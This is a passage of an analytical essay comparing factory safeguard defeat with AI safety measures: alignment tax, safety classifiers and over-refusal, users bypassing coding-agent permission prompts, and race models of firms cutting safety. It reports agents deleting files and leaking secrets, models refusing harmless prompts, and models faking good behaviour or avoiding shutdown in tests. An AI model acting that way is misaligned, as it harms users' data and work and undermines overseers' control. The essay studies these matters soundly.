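The judge's word "normalized" recalls the sociologist Diane Vaughan's theory of how organisations come to accept danger. She developed it by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 when hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they applied a fix each time, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable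 risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. When a departure from the standard does no harm, people treat it as the new standard and judge the next departure against it.

Part of the Ajin record fits. Operators went into the cells without a lock day after day and almost always came out with the tip changed and the line running. Elsea, who had been there about three months, could see her team leader and supervisor do the same.

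The managers at Ajin are harder to fit into Vaughan's account. She had expected to find that NASA's managers broke safety rules to keep to the launch schedule, but as she told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, the apparent violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". NASA's engineers had examined the damaged seals and approved them through official reviews. At Ajin, nobody approved entry without a lock. The rule did not change, and managers described the practice in writing as a breach and a danger. Their conduct is closer to the ordinary misconduct Vaughan had expected to find at NASA.

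The theory also describes a gradual decline, but there is no evidence of one at Ajin. The October 2014 email describes a habit that was already established. Operators may once have locked out every time and slowly stopped, but it is just as possible that lockout had never been routine on that line.

This difference affects which remedy is suitable. People who have stopped seeing a danger may need someone to point it out, but Ajin's managers had read three emails about theirs. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's theory to AI companies and argues that adding rules is unlikely to be enough, because normalisation works through rule-following. Ajin's existing rule would have been enough if the supervisors had applied it. The Ajin case is therefore a better guide to AI safety measures that remain official policy but are ignored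 than to measures that a company formally reviews and relaxes.

### Evidence that starts with a death

The Ajin case is known in such detail because someone died, so it can't show how dangerous a single entry without a lock is. If five operators each went in four times a day, six days a week, they would have made more than 10,000 entries in the twenty months between the first email and Elsea's death. These figures are invented, but Meadows's testimony suggests they are not far-fetched. If the risk per entry was that low, an operator could skip lockout for years without learning how dangerous it was.

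The case also cannot show that the quota, the overtime or the managers' tolerance caused the death, because plants where nobody died may have had all three. The reporter behind the Bloomberg Businessweek article told Yeager, in *Alabama's Auto Suppliers*, that deaths at the state's suppliers were fairly rare, although in 2015 the risk of amputation was twice the industry's national rate. The German survey found more defeated safeguards where superiors tolerated them, but it compared many firms, and this case covers only one.

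The warnings should be interpreted with similar caution. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on patient safety, calls it a seemingly universal truth that early warning signals come to light after major accidents. Prosecutors read Ajin's emails because Elsea had died. Safety managers at other plants have presumably written the same complaint about lockout, but where nobody was hurt, investigators had no such reason to read it.

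More examples of deaths would not solve the problem. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes one from December 2024, in which an 18-year-old was cleaning a sensor inside a robot enclosure when a colleague, unaware that he was there, reset the machine from the control panel. The case closely resembles Ajin, but it also came to notice because someone died. A rate would have to come from shifts chosen without regard to their outcome, such as an hour of security footage from each of a hundred randomly selected plants.

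## What AI safety measures cost and which of them invite removal

Lockout at Ajin added about two minutes to each welding-tip change. The drawbacks of an AI safety measure are harder to quantify because they take several forms. Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics, a filter uses computing power and sometimes blocks a harmless question, and testing can delay a launch. Researchers have measured the effects of safety training and filters, and the results range from almost nothing to a loss of half of a model's accuracy.

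### Measuring the safety tax

Researchers who study training usually measure only the capability part of the safety tax, using a general test that has nothing to do with safety:

Safety tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* and call the result the "alignment tax". They took Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that anyone can download, and trained it first to imitate safe answers and then to prefer better answers to worse ones. After this training, its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, fell from 67.28 to 43.25. The tax was therefore 24.03 points, more than a third of the original score.

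| Test | Before | After ordinary safety training | Tax | After modified training | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.28 | 43.25 | 24.03 | 57.67 | 9.61 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 71.07 | 69.00 | 2.07 | 70.00 | 1.07 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 22.90 | 26.94 | −4.04 | 27.95 | −5.05 |

The same training lowered scores by 24 points on one test and 2 on another, so a claim about a measure's tax means little without the name of the test. The negative tax on GPQA is weak evidence of a gain, because the questions offer four answers each and all three scores are close to the 25% a model would get by guessing.

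Sun, Zhang and colleagues designed the modified training to reduce the tax. Each training step changes the model's internal numbers in some direction. The researchers use a small sample of general tasks to estimate which directions matter for general ability, then remove any change in those directions from every safety step. Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, and general ability depended only on the first. If a safety step would change the first by 3 and the second by 4, the method would leave the first alone and still change the second by 4. A real model has billions of these numbers, and the estimate is accurate only for small steps, which is one reason some tax remains.

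The method also increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes in a comparison on another small model. On the Llama model, it lost some of the safety gain. The score on StrongReject, a test of how models respond to harmful requests, was 99.87 after ordinary safety training and 94.48 after the modified version, although two of the four safety scores improved. A developer that switched to the modified version could call it a replacement, but as measured by StrongReject, the switch would remove some of the protection.

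### Safety training on reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest losses, from a March 2025 experiment on s1.1-32B. This is a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. The researchers gave it safety training with 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of thinking and a flat refusal. The examples in SafeChain, which other researchers built, contain long reasoning before the answer.

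The researchers then asked each version 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen in training, and a second model judged whether the answers were harmful. They also measured each version's accuracy on two mathematics tests and GPQA.

| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
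| With DirectRefusal added | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.31% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.91 points, about half of the model's original accuracy. The model became less accurate than it was before its reasoning training, so a buyer would have had no reason to choose it over the ordinary model. A likely cause of the drop is that a thousand examples of short, fixed thinking taught the model to stop thinking early. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.09 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

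The results varied between models. On DeepSeek32B, another reasoning model built on the same base, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by about one point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third model, LIMO32B, it lowered the score by eight points, and the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A large drop in score therefore does not guarantee safer answers. The harmful share also includes minor offences, since one question that the researchers treat as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word.

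Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment shows only how much reasoning ability a model can lose when the method is crude. They used two small datasets and about 10 to 15 minutes of training on eight chips. A commercial developer can mix safety examples with mathematics problems, test the result and try again, and one that saw such a loss would look for another method before launch.

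### Smaller losses in 2026

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models on safety and general problems together. When safety and reasoning conflicted, they subtracted the part of the safety step that would harm reasoning. Their version of the formula sets the tax to zero whenever the score rises. The 14-billion-parameter model's average on five general tests rose from 73.35 to 73.84, so its tax was zero. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on those tests fell by 0.68 points, while its average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80.

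That average hides two drawbacks. The smaller model's score on one of two programming tests fell from 39.76 to 33.73. The model also refused far more prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, with refusals rising from 4.67% to 47.67% after safety training. Extra training on harmless examples reduced this to 22.33% but slightly lowered the safety score. Judging by the safety scores, the model that lost only 0.68 points was the one that refused almost half of these harmless prompts. The general tests could not detect these refusals because they contained mathematics, programming and exam questions, which give a model little reason to refuse.

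Developers can also start earlier, while a model is first learning language. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text. They then asked the model to choose between two actions in situations where an AI could, for example, avoid being shut down. The share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, and average performance on seven general tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of this early training gave most of the benefit, so a developer would not have to retrain a model from scratch. However, the models were small, and choosing between two written options differs from refusing a dangerous request, so these results can't be compared directly with those of Huang and colleagues.

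The evidence from 2026 suggests that the loss of usefulness from safety training depends more on the training method than on safety itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and warns against assuming that the loss is unavoidable. It also recommends that reports on defences against misuse include wrongly refused requests and computing costs, which an accuracy score leaves out.

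### Computing power and refused questions

Safety classifiers are filters that check the questions to a model, its answers or both, and block what they classify as dangerous. The best figures on refusals and computing come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is therefore reporting on its own product. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the updated version also increased computing costs by 23.7%, while a later system adds only about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

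The new system needs less computation mostly because it checks fewer conversations thoroughly. As a model writes an answer, it produces internal values that are normally discarded. A simple calculation called a probe checks these values for signs of danger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the system, estimates that a probe for an open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word, while a small separate classifier would need roughly 8 billion. The probe checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the larger classifier. By the paper's measure, the new system has 3.5% of the old one's overhead. The old overhead was 23.7%, so the new one is about 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

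The saving in computing power is well supported, but the fall in wrongly refused questions is less certain, and the improvement for users may be small. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the technical paper also gives the previous system's refusal rate on live traffic as 0.073%, and measured from there, the drop is only about 32%. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries, 0.038% and 0.036%. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It counts every query the system would have refused, including any that were dangerous.

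Other developers have reduced the cost of screening in a similar way. *Exstill* (2026), a paper that proposes a chip for language models, describes a Google system in which a probe passes about 8% of traffic to a full language model. The combination works better than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Not all screening has become cheap. OpenAI has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever its Astra model uses tools for outside customers, and it acknowledges a "significant compute cost". *Exstill* gives no figure for this cost, and its authors have a reason to make screening look expensive, because they propose a faster chip for it.

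### Weeks of testing

Testing a model before release doesn't change its answers or make them more expensive to produce. The main cost is revenue lost to delay. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, and thirty specialists need four weeks to test it. If the launch has to wait for them, the developer loses $140 million in revenue, while the specialists' pay for those weeks comes to less than $1 million even at $300,000 a year each. If a competitor launches in the meantime, the developer may also lose some customers permanently.

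These figures are invented, but they show why the number of weeks alone is a poor measure of the tax. The same specialists may not delay the launch at all if they work while engineers are still finishing the product, but they may delay it by months if they find a problem in the last week. A useful estimate would depend on when the developer could have launched without the tests, which outsiders seldom know.

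### The incentive matrix for three AI safety measures

The incentive matrix that designers fill in for a robot cell also works for AI safety measures, with two added columns. One is for who gains, since that may be a user or a company, and the other is for money, because a developer pays the computing bill. As before, 0 means no benefit, + a minor one and ++ a substantial one. The ratings are the author's judgments, based on the figures above where there are any.

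| Measure and task | Who gains from removal | Possible with the measure in place? | Speed | Capability | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training: ordinary problems | Developer and users | Yes | 0 | + | 0 |
| Refusal training: harmless request that looks dangerous | User | Often no | + | ++ | 0 |
| Output classifier, 2025 version: ordinary traffic | Developer | Yes | + | 0 | ++ |
| Output classifier, later version: ordinary traffic | Developer | Yes | 0 | 0 | + |
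| Output classifier: harmless request that it blocks | User | No | + | ++ | 0 |
| Testing: launch with time to spare | Developer | Yes | 0 | 0 | + |
| Testing: launch ahead of a competitor | Developer | No | ++ | 0 | ++ |

Refusal training gets a + on ordinary problems if the developer uses one of the better methods of 2026, but would get a ++ with DirectRefusal. The classifiers' money ratings follow from their overhead. For every $100 million a developer spends on computing answers, the 2025 version would add $23.7 million and the later one about $1 million.

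Each of the three measures sometimes blocks a task, so all of them would fail DGUV's test for machines. They can be told apart by how often they block tasks, and figures for this exist for classifiers. Someone who asks a model 20 questions a day would get a wrongful refusal about every 13 days at a rate of 0.38%, and about every 100 days at 0.05%, which most people would hardly notice.

But the refusals won't fall evenly on all users. A toxicologist may spend the whole day asking questions that look dangerous, and the model of Sun, Liu and colleagues refused 22.33% of similar prompts. The filter then blocks work the toxicologist has to do, even though refusals seem rare when averaged over all users. Similarly, the fence around a robot cell obstructs the maintenance worker who has to clear jams several times a shift, but not the people who walk past it.

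Unlike a worker with a spare actuator, the toxicologist usually cannot switch the classifier off. The developer can, but it has less incentive to do so than the user. Removing the later classifier would save the developer about 1% of its computing costs and expose it to whatever misuse the classifier now stops. Blocked users can still put pressure on the developer by complaining or moving to another company's model. The most likely result is an exception for toxicologists or a more lenient setting. Whether that counts as removal depends on what else protects against the same misuse.

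Testing before a contested launch is the most vulnerable of the three to removal. It can make the launch date impossible to meet, and the company that gains from cutting the tests short also decides how long they last. The company gains most from cutting them short just before the launch, when finishing them would delay it most. Outside rules or the developer's own commitments may prevent the company from doing so, but they are not included in the matrix.

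### Which measures should last

If AI developers and users treat safety measures the way machine workers treat safeguards, they will keep measures that use few resources and are unobtrusive, but remove those that block a necessary task. In the later German survey, respondents reported that light barriers, which hinder work little, were defeated much less often than interlocked doors. A classifier that reads values the model has already computed resembles a light barrier. DirectRefusal is more like a guard that stops a press from working.

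In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue that the higher a measure's safety tax, meaning what developers give up by using it, the stronger their incentive to go ahead without it. As an extreme example, they say that building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010 would be safe, but nobody would do it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, is now standard, and Dung and Mai point out that it also makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers. They know of no leading system trained by iterated amplification, in which a person breaks every task into smaller ones for weaker AI systems to solve, and they attribute this to the cost of the human work.

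Neither example shows developers removing a safety measure, though. They kept the first method partly because it makes their products better, so its survival is weak evidence about measures that only cost money. They never adopted the second, like a factory that never bought the guard. The incentive to remove a measure may well be the same as the incentive not to adopt it, but a count of abandoned measures would miss the ones that were too expensive to adopt.

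Other evidence fits less well. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, months before it tested the more efficient system on live traffic. If the deployed version needed anything like 23.7% more computing, the company accepted a large overhead and then worked to reduce it. OpenAI also added monitoring of Astra even though it is costly. Neither measure has been in place for long, so both are weak evidence about what happens after years of commercial pressure.

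The classifier may last because it imposes little burden, but Anthropic may equally have decided to keep it first and then had its engineers reduce the burden. In that case, most surviving measures would impose little burden even if burden had never determined which ones survived. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to record each measure's burden when a developer introduced it and then follow all the measures, including those the developer dropped. They would also need to compare commercial models' performance before and after safety training and count the days that testing delayed launches, because the academic experiments on small open models provide neither measurement.

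If cheap measures last longest, a developer could end up with many measures and still be poorly protected. Dung and Mai compared seven training methods and found that the cheap ones tend to fail under the same conditions, for example when a model learns to fake good behaviour during training. The two most expensive methods avoid most of these weaknesses. Dung and Mai give the example of ten measures that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always coincide, the ten protect no better than one. A factory would have the same problem if one spare actuator could defeat all three switches on a door. They call their comparison exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on measured failure rates.

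## Users who switch off approval prompts on AI coding agents

A programmer can switch off a coding agent's permission prompts with one setting, whereas a toxicologist usually cannot switch off the classifier that blocks a question about poisons. These prompts are the closest measured parallel to the interlock on a robot cell. Both stop work until a person acts, and that person can bypass them. The evidence on prompts is in one respect better than the evidence on machines, because companies that sell coding agents can log what users do, while the German insurers had to ask people for estimates.

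### What a prompt interrupts

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the model's requests on the user's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The user opens a project and asks for something, such as fixing a faulty login page. The model requests an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The program performs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. One session can include hundreds of these steps. The agent has the same access to the computer as its user.

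A wrong command can therefore do a lot of damage. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of 13 agents misusing files, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents overwrote files in 44% of those 207 cases, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. Where the outcome was known, the damage could not be undone in 40% of cases.

A permission prompt gives the user a chance to stop such a command before it runs. In March 2026, Anthropic's coding agent asked for approval before every command and file change, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic acknowledged that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such prompts. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which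 defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

In a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people had to approve or deny every action of an agent. They spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds per prompt. At that rate, a programmer who gets a hundred prompts a day spends 13 minutes on them, slightly more than the ten minutes a shift that lockout would have taken an operator at Ajin. The total time lost is probably greater, because the agent sits idle while its user is away, and the user has to interrupt other work to answer.

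### Prompts approved unread and prompts silenced

Users can bypass the prompts by approving them unread or by turning them off. Approving a prompt unread is like skipping lockout, because afterwards nobody can tell it from a careful approval. Turning the prompts off is more like leaving a spare actuator in the door switch, because the bypass stays in place and can be found later.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company suspects that many people have stopped reading what they approve, a habit known as approval fatigue. The 97% rate doesn't prove this, because careful readers would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% of commands were objectionable. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But people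 may reject a plan because they want a different design, which has little to do with how closely they look for danger.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some time bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. The second figure counts somebody who once silenced the prompt for a harmless command the same as somebody who has worked without prompts for a year. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

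Experienced users switch off approval prompts more often than new users, according to an earlier Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

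An operator who stands inside a running robot cell with a hand on the emergency stop relies on the same method. This works against slow mistakes, such as an agent spending ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but a command that deletes a folder finishes before anyone can react. The increase in interruptions is also small, and experienced users still interrupt fewer than 10% of work steps.

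People who reach 750 sessions may have preferred working this way from the start, so the curve alone doesn't show that anyone changed. A survey by Salerno and colleagues provides some evidence that people do, since 33.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered its questions on permissions said they had become less careful about prompts over time. That would fit the normalisation of deviance, because nearly every unread approval turns out fine.

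### A quarter of sessions and a quarter of machines

The 25% figure is a share of sessions, whereas German respondents thought people had defeated a safeguard on 27.2% of machines. The two figures are close only by coincidence.

A machine is counted once, even if it stands in a workshop for years, but a programmer who opens twenty short sessions a day is counted twenty times. If ten programmers run 100 sessions a week, and one of them runs 25 of those with the checks always bypassed, then a quarter of the sessions run without checks even though the other nine programmers have never changed the setting.

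The German figure also combines temporary and permanent defeating. The Claude Code figure includes only sessions that start with the checks off, so it excludes users who turn them off partway through and users whose rules suppress most of the prompts. It may also include sessions that do little harm, since Anthropic's March post advised people to skip the checks only in isolated environments, where an agent can't reach anything important, and some users presumably follow this advice. The factory equivalent would be a robot running without a fence in an empty hall, but few factories have an empty hall.

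The closest equivalent to the German figure would be the share of users who currently have the checks switched off, permanently or for certain tasks. The 62% doesn't measure that either, because it can only count what people have done at some time, so it includes users who have since gone back to reading every prompt.

The two records do allow a comparison of effort. Defeating a machine safeguard took the workers in the 2004 study about 12 minutes, while a programmer can bypass the checks in seconds. If ease determined whether people removed a safeguard, far more than a quarter of sessions should start without checks. The three quarters that start with checks are evidence against the pessimistic view that people always get rid of a burdensome measure once they can. But the evidence is weak if those users just click through the prompts, since each prompt then takes them eight seconds or less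 and protects them very little.

### Users of other agents

The Claude Code figures cover one product and come from the company that sells it. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used several agents, including GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. They found that 64% of the developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. This was least common for reading passwords or other sensitive files (21%) and most common for using the internet or an outside service (36%), so users make some distinction by risk.

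Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving an agent's actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some actions without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without reading them.

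Wu and colleagues also asked about security incidents, and the answers don't fit well with the idea that people drop a safety measure because they never hear about harm. Of the developers who knew of an incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more actions. In addition, 62% of the developers were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, and many approved actions without close review anyway, whereas the German workers on machines with defeated safeguards rarely felt unsafe. Hearing that someone else lost files may influence developers less than approving a hundred actions that day without trouble.

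The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits. Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample, and they discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had rushed through the questionnaire.

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, and 22.4% refused blanket permission because they preferred to decide each time. Another 20.6% approved by default. The first figure is probably too high, since people like to describe themselves as careful, but even a much smaller careful group would matter in judging whether anything can replace the prompts.

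Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 damage reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information to judge the command. But these reports, like accident reports from factories, leave out the cases where nothing went wrong, so they cannot show how much riskier it is to work without prompts.

### What 1,053 testers approved

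To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that it was a coding study, and they worked with the agent in a specially prepared environment. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

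The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The figures of 137 and 110 can be calculated from the other published numbers. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. In this test, adding a person to the check raised the share caught by barely half a percentage point.

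The testers also got worse with repetition, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. Anthropic doesn't state whether the vendor chose the position of the command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest. Still, a decline would be consistent with earlier research. Salerno and colleagues cite studies of phone users who paid little attention to the permissions that apps requested, and of computer users who stopped noticing security warnings the more often they saw them.

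The 13.6% figure is less certain than the decline. The testers were working on somebody else's code and had nothing of their own to lose, and people whose own files are at risk may read more closely. The dangerous commands were also planted. A real agent's mistakes are often less obvious, which could make them harder for both people and the check to catch. Anthropic also designed the study, sells the product, and published the result when announcing the change that the result supports.

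Yan's experiment, which had no company sponsor, gave a very different number. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time.

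Much of the difference probably comes from the design. More than a third of the actions were out of place, so participants had reason to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers faced one bad command among dozens of routine ones. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. An unwanted lounge pass also differs from a dangerous command, since some people may have liked the idea. The experiment was small, and its author published it as a preprint, but it does show that people supervising an agent can do much better than 13.6% if the prompts are few and clear and often matter.

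Showing fewer prompts did not help by itself, though. In a second group, a model approved the actions that looked harmless and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unwanted ones. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than those who saw all 18 actions. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

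Another way to reduce prompts is to make more actions harmless. A sandbox is a closed-off part of the computer where an agent can run commands without reaching the rest. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatically approving sandboxed commands cuts prompts in Claude Code by 84%, and notes that Codex and GitHub Copilot take the same approach. Like the camera beside the gripper in the robot cell, a sandbox gives people less reason to bypass the safeguard.

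### Removal or replacement

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the built-in starting mode for sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves. Under the new default, a person no longer decides whether to allow each action. Whether this reduces protection depends on how well those decisions prevented harm.

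The tester study is the main argument for calling this a replacement, because a measure that stops 89% of dangerous commands protects better than one that stops 13.6%. The new default also adds protection for people who had written very broad rules, because the check ignores those rules while it is running. It also burdens users less. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the check submit about 25% more finished code changes, although they chose to adopt it and may have been busier to begin with.

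The company's other evidence, from sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, is weaker than it looks. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. These percentages exclude sessions that weren't flagged. If the systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of sessions with the check, serious harm would have been slightly more common with the check, occurring in 0.072% of all such sessions compared with 0.063% of all manual ones. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

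The argument for calling the change a removal starts with careful users. Anthropic concedes in its earlier post that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. In March it still recommended using the check in isolated environments. Five months later it made the check the default for ordinary work, while advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic had strengthened the check by then, and an outside firm, Apollo Research, had tested it. But a user who never opens the settings may not know about the advice.

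The new default also mostly reaches the wrong people. Users who never changed the setting, and so still saw prompts, move to the check automatically. Those who chose a different default, including a complete bypass, are at most asked whether they want to switch. The users with the least protection therefore have to opt in, and the few who really read their prompts lose them unless they object.

For most users, the change still replaced one safeguard with another. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the check would catch more mistakes even if people working on their own projects were four times as attentive as the testers and the check missed real mistakes twice as often as planted ones. But careful reviewers of high-stakes work lost a safeguard, unless they switch manual approval back on.

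That verdict depends on comparing the check with what people actually do with prompts. OSHA's rule on using tags in place of locks is stricter, because an employer can't argue that a tag is good enough when nobody at the plant uses the locks. If that argument were allowed, Ajin could have replaced its locks with almost anything. A prompt that users approve unread protects them very little, so the comparison with actual behaviour is the right one for predicting harm. But under that comparison, the more users neglect a measure, the easier it is for a company to show that something cheaper is just as good. An independent test on people's own projects, with careful reviewers counted separately, would show how much protection the old prompts could have given.

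## Developers that loosen their own safety rules

A programmer can turn off permission prompts without telling anyone, but an AI developer that loosens its published safety framework usually has to explain why. The explanation tends to involve competitors: if one company holds a model back until it is safe, another will launch first and nobody will be any safer. Economists have modeled this argument and identified the conditions under which it holds.

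### Why more rivals mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. The first firm to build AGI wins a very large prize. A catastrophe hurts every firm, including the careful ones.

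Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms divide the same total resources, they spend a larger share of the total on speed and the risk rises. A simple example suggests why. Suppose firms start out equal, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and one firm moves money from safety to raise its speed spending by 10%. With two firms, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. With ten, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a relative gain of about 9%.

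A small example shows where this leads. It simplifies a payoff formula from Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. All firms have the same budget, and the share a firm spends on speed is also the probability of disaster if that firm wins. A winner that avoids disaster gets 1, and a disaster costs every firm 1:

Payoff = chance of winning × (1 − own speed share) − probability of disaster

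Suppose two firms agree to spend 10% on speed. Each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.35. If one firm quietly raises its share to 15%, its chance of winning rises to 60%, the probability of disaster rises to 13%, and its payoff rises to 0.6 × 0.85 − 0.13 = 0.38. The other firm's payoff falls to 0.23, so it has a reason to speed up too. They stop adjusting only when both spend 20%, because neither can then gain by changing its own share. Each then gets 0.20, compared with 0.35 under the agreement.

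The same calculation for larger numbers of firms gives these results.

| Firms | Speed share, and probability of disaster | Payoff for each firm | Payoff for a firm that stops alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

With five firms, everyone would be better off if nobody had entered the race. But a firm that drops out still suffers if one of the other four causes a disaster, and it gives up its own chance of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar cutoff in their own model, a number of firms above which all of them keep racing although they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, this helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology.

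The link between the number of firms and the risk is less settled than the table suggests. One of the three economists had reached the opposite result a year earlier. In the model in *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes every firm less reckless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can make firms release AI too early, but also that some firms hold back so that their rivals do the risky experimenting. In most of the models, a firm bears only part of the harm it risks and keeps most of what it gains by being faster.

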